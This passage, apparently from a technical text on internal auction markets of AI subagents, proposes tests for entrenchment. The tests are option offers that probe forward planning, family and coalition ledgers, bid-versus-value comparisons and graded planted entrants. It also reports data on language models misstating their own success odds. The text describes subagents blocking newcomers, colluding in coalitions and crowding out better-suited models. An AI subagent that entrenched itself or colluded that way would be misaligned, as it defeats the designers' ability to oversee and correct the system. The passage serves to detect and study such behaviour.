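The planted entrant can show that an incumbent stays in control, but not whether the incumbent plans ahead to do so. To test that, the designer can offer a subagent an option that costs 2 credits now and pays 5 if the subagent still has control ten auctions later. No other subagent can collect the 5, so the option has no effect on the resale price. Accepting makes sense only if the subagent counts profits from later auctions and believes it has more than a 40% chance of keeping control.

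In one version, the tenth auction runs normally. In the other, the designer announces that it will pick the controller at random from five subagents. The chance of collecting is then 20%, so the option costs 2 credits and returns 1 on average.

| Normal auction | Random choice | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Refuses | The subagent plans ahead and expects to keep control |
| Refuses | Refuses | The subagent is myopic, or expects to lose control |
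| Accepts | Accepts | Something other than future control explains the choice |

A third version, which pays the 5 credits immediately, tests whether the subagent understands the offer. The designer should judge planning by the early decision, not the later bid, because by the tenth auction the 5 credits are part of the current transaction and even a myopic subagent would bid up to 5 more than usual.

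Accepting a sacrifice doesn't prove that a subagent models the future, because selection can favor such sacrifices without any planning, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners. The designer can therefore run the test once with a fixed population and again while the market breeds new subagents. If acceptance rises only with breeding, the selection rule needs changing more than the bidders do. Krueger and colleagues' game is the closest published experiment, but it had no auctions, and the version for internal markets is only a proposal.

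### Adding up accounts by family and coalition

A subagent that takes repeated losses may not be harmless, even if it seems likely to go bankrupt, because its losses may be another family member's income. Suppose an incumbent worth 10 usually buys a state for 8 from its own child, which paid 6 for the state before. When a newcomer worth 12 arrives, the incumbent blocks it by paying 12 in each of six rounds.

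| Gain over six rounds | Usual price of 8 | Blocking price of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | +12 | −12 |
| Child | +12 | +36 |
| Family | +24 | +24 |

The family pays no credits to block the newcomer, but it gives up a sale, because the newcomer would have paid up to 12 for a state worth 10 to the incumbent. A ledger of payments doesn't include the lost sale, so the designer has to record losing bids too.

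The designer can identify families from parentage records, but coalitions of unrelated subagents are harder to find. A market of 20 subagents contains 190 pairs. If a test flags 5% of innocent pairs, it will flag nine or ten by chance. The designer can therefore search for suspicious pairs in one half of the trading record and check them against the other half.

*Economy of Minds* gives the accounting formula for coalitions and tracks families' wealth in its chip-design task. In one run, a planner's family reproduced twice and kept dominating the auctions. The chart alone isn't enough to tell whether a better outsider could have replaced that family. Using the formula to search a working market for coalitions remains a proposal.

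### Comparing winning bids with measured value

The designer can also compare what subagents pay for a state with what the state turns out to be worth. Chang and colleagues did this in small tasks where they knew the true values. Gemp and colleagues checked one link of their translation market, where a subagent had learned to bid 0.88 to turn Spanish text into English. Bids later in the chain implied that the work was worth 0.85 after costs.

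That check compares bids with other bids, so if an incumbent keeps prices low at a later step, earlier bids can match those prices and still be wrong. For a better measure, the designer can start from saved states, try different capable subagents at each remaining step, and average the final rewards minus costs. The designer can then compare the best result with the winning bid.

Repeated winning bids above a subagent's own worth suggest that it is either blocking rivals or overestimating its worth. Winning bids far below its worth suggest weak competition or collusion, but bidding somewhat below worth is normal in a first-price auction, even among similar rivals.

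An incumbent can be entrenched even when its bid is close to its value, as the earlier example with rent showed, so comparing the two works best alongside the planted entrant. Published work has compared bids with value, but using the gap to diagnose entrenchment is a proposal.

### Frozen bids and unsuitable entrants

A market can pass these tests just because its incumbent had no chance to respond. The generalist test in *Economy of Minds* had this weakness, because subagents couldn't change their bids. A designer who plans to freeze the market once it is deployed should still run the tests with live bidding, because entrenchment during training determines which subagents remain by then.

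The choice of entrant can also mislead. An entrant worth 9 credits should lose to an incumbent worth 10, so its failure isn't evidence of entrenchment. An entrant worth 50 may win despite a barrier that would stop most real improvements. The designer can plant entrants worth 10.50, 11, 12 and 15 in separate runs to find the smallest advantage that reliably wins. If those worth 12 or less usually fail and those worth 15 usually succeed, an entrant needs an advantage of somewhere between 2 and 5 credits to displace the incumbent.

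Even a strong entrant must sell the state it leaves to another subagent. If only one subagent can act on that state, the resale price may collapse, as it did in Gemp and colleagues' one-bidder markets. The entrant would then go bankrupt even if the incumbent did nothing to keep it out.

### Bidders that misjudge their own chances

A good entrant may also fail because it underestimates its own ability. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six language models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 programming tasks. They compared the estimates with actual results and used them to simulate auctions.

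| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were equally successful at the tasks, but Gemini won almost 16 times as many auctions. These were auctions for work, so a lower bid was better. Each model faced only a random price limit between $0 and $1, with no rivals, and won if its bid was below the limit. The bid was the payment on success that would let the model break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

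bid = (expected token cost + $2 × chance of failure) / chance of success

Ignoring token costs, an agent that states a 92.9% chance of success bids $0.15 and wins about 85% of the time, while one that states a 63.2% chance bids $1.16 and never wins. GPT-5.2 won a few auctions only because it was more confident about some tasks. If it had stated its true success rate of 80.6% every time, it would have bid $0.48 and won about half the auctions.

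The models also underestimated their costs. Gemini predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000. Only the two Claude models predicted their own success better than a forecast that gave every task the same average chance of success. Gemini still earned the largest profit, about $0.30 per task, so profit alone would not have shown that it was overconfident.

These results show that a strong model can lose in the planted-entrant test even when no one blocks it. GPT-5.2 was the strongest single model on the live market's 50 tasks when it had better programming tools, but as an entrant it would have lost most auctions. A designer could easily have mistaken this for entrenchment. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of the live market's drop in solved tasks, from 29 to 23, to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more often and performed poorly. Gemini crowded out better-suited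 models through overconfidence rather than a plan to exclude them.

The designer can separate misjudgment from entrenchment by giving bidders their past records. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its past successes and errors in judgment, the average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. Average profit in the simulated auctions hardly changed, because the models still couldn't predict well enough which tasks they would fail. The live market solved 28 tasks when its bidders had similar information, but that falls between the two earlier results and may be due to chance. The models date from the second half of 2025, and newer ones may estimate their chances more accurately.

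The designer can avoid the problem for the planted entrant by basing its bids on its measured worth. A second set of runs, in which the entrant estimates its own worth, would show how much of any delay comes from the entrant misjudging that worth.
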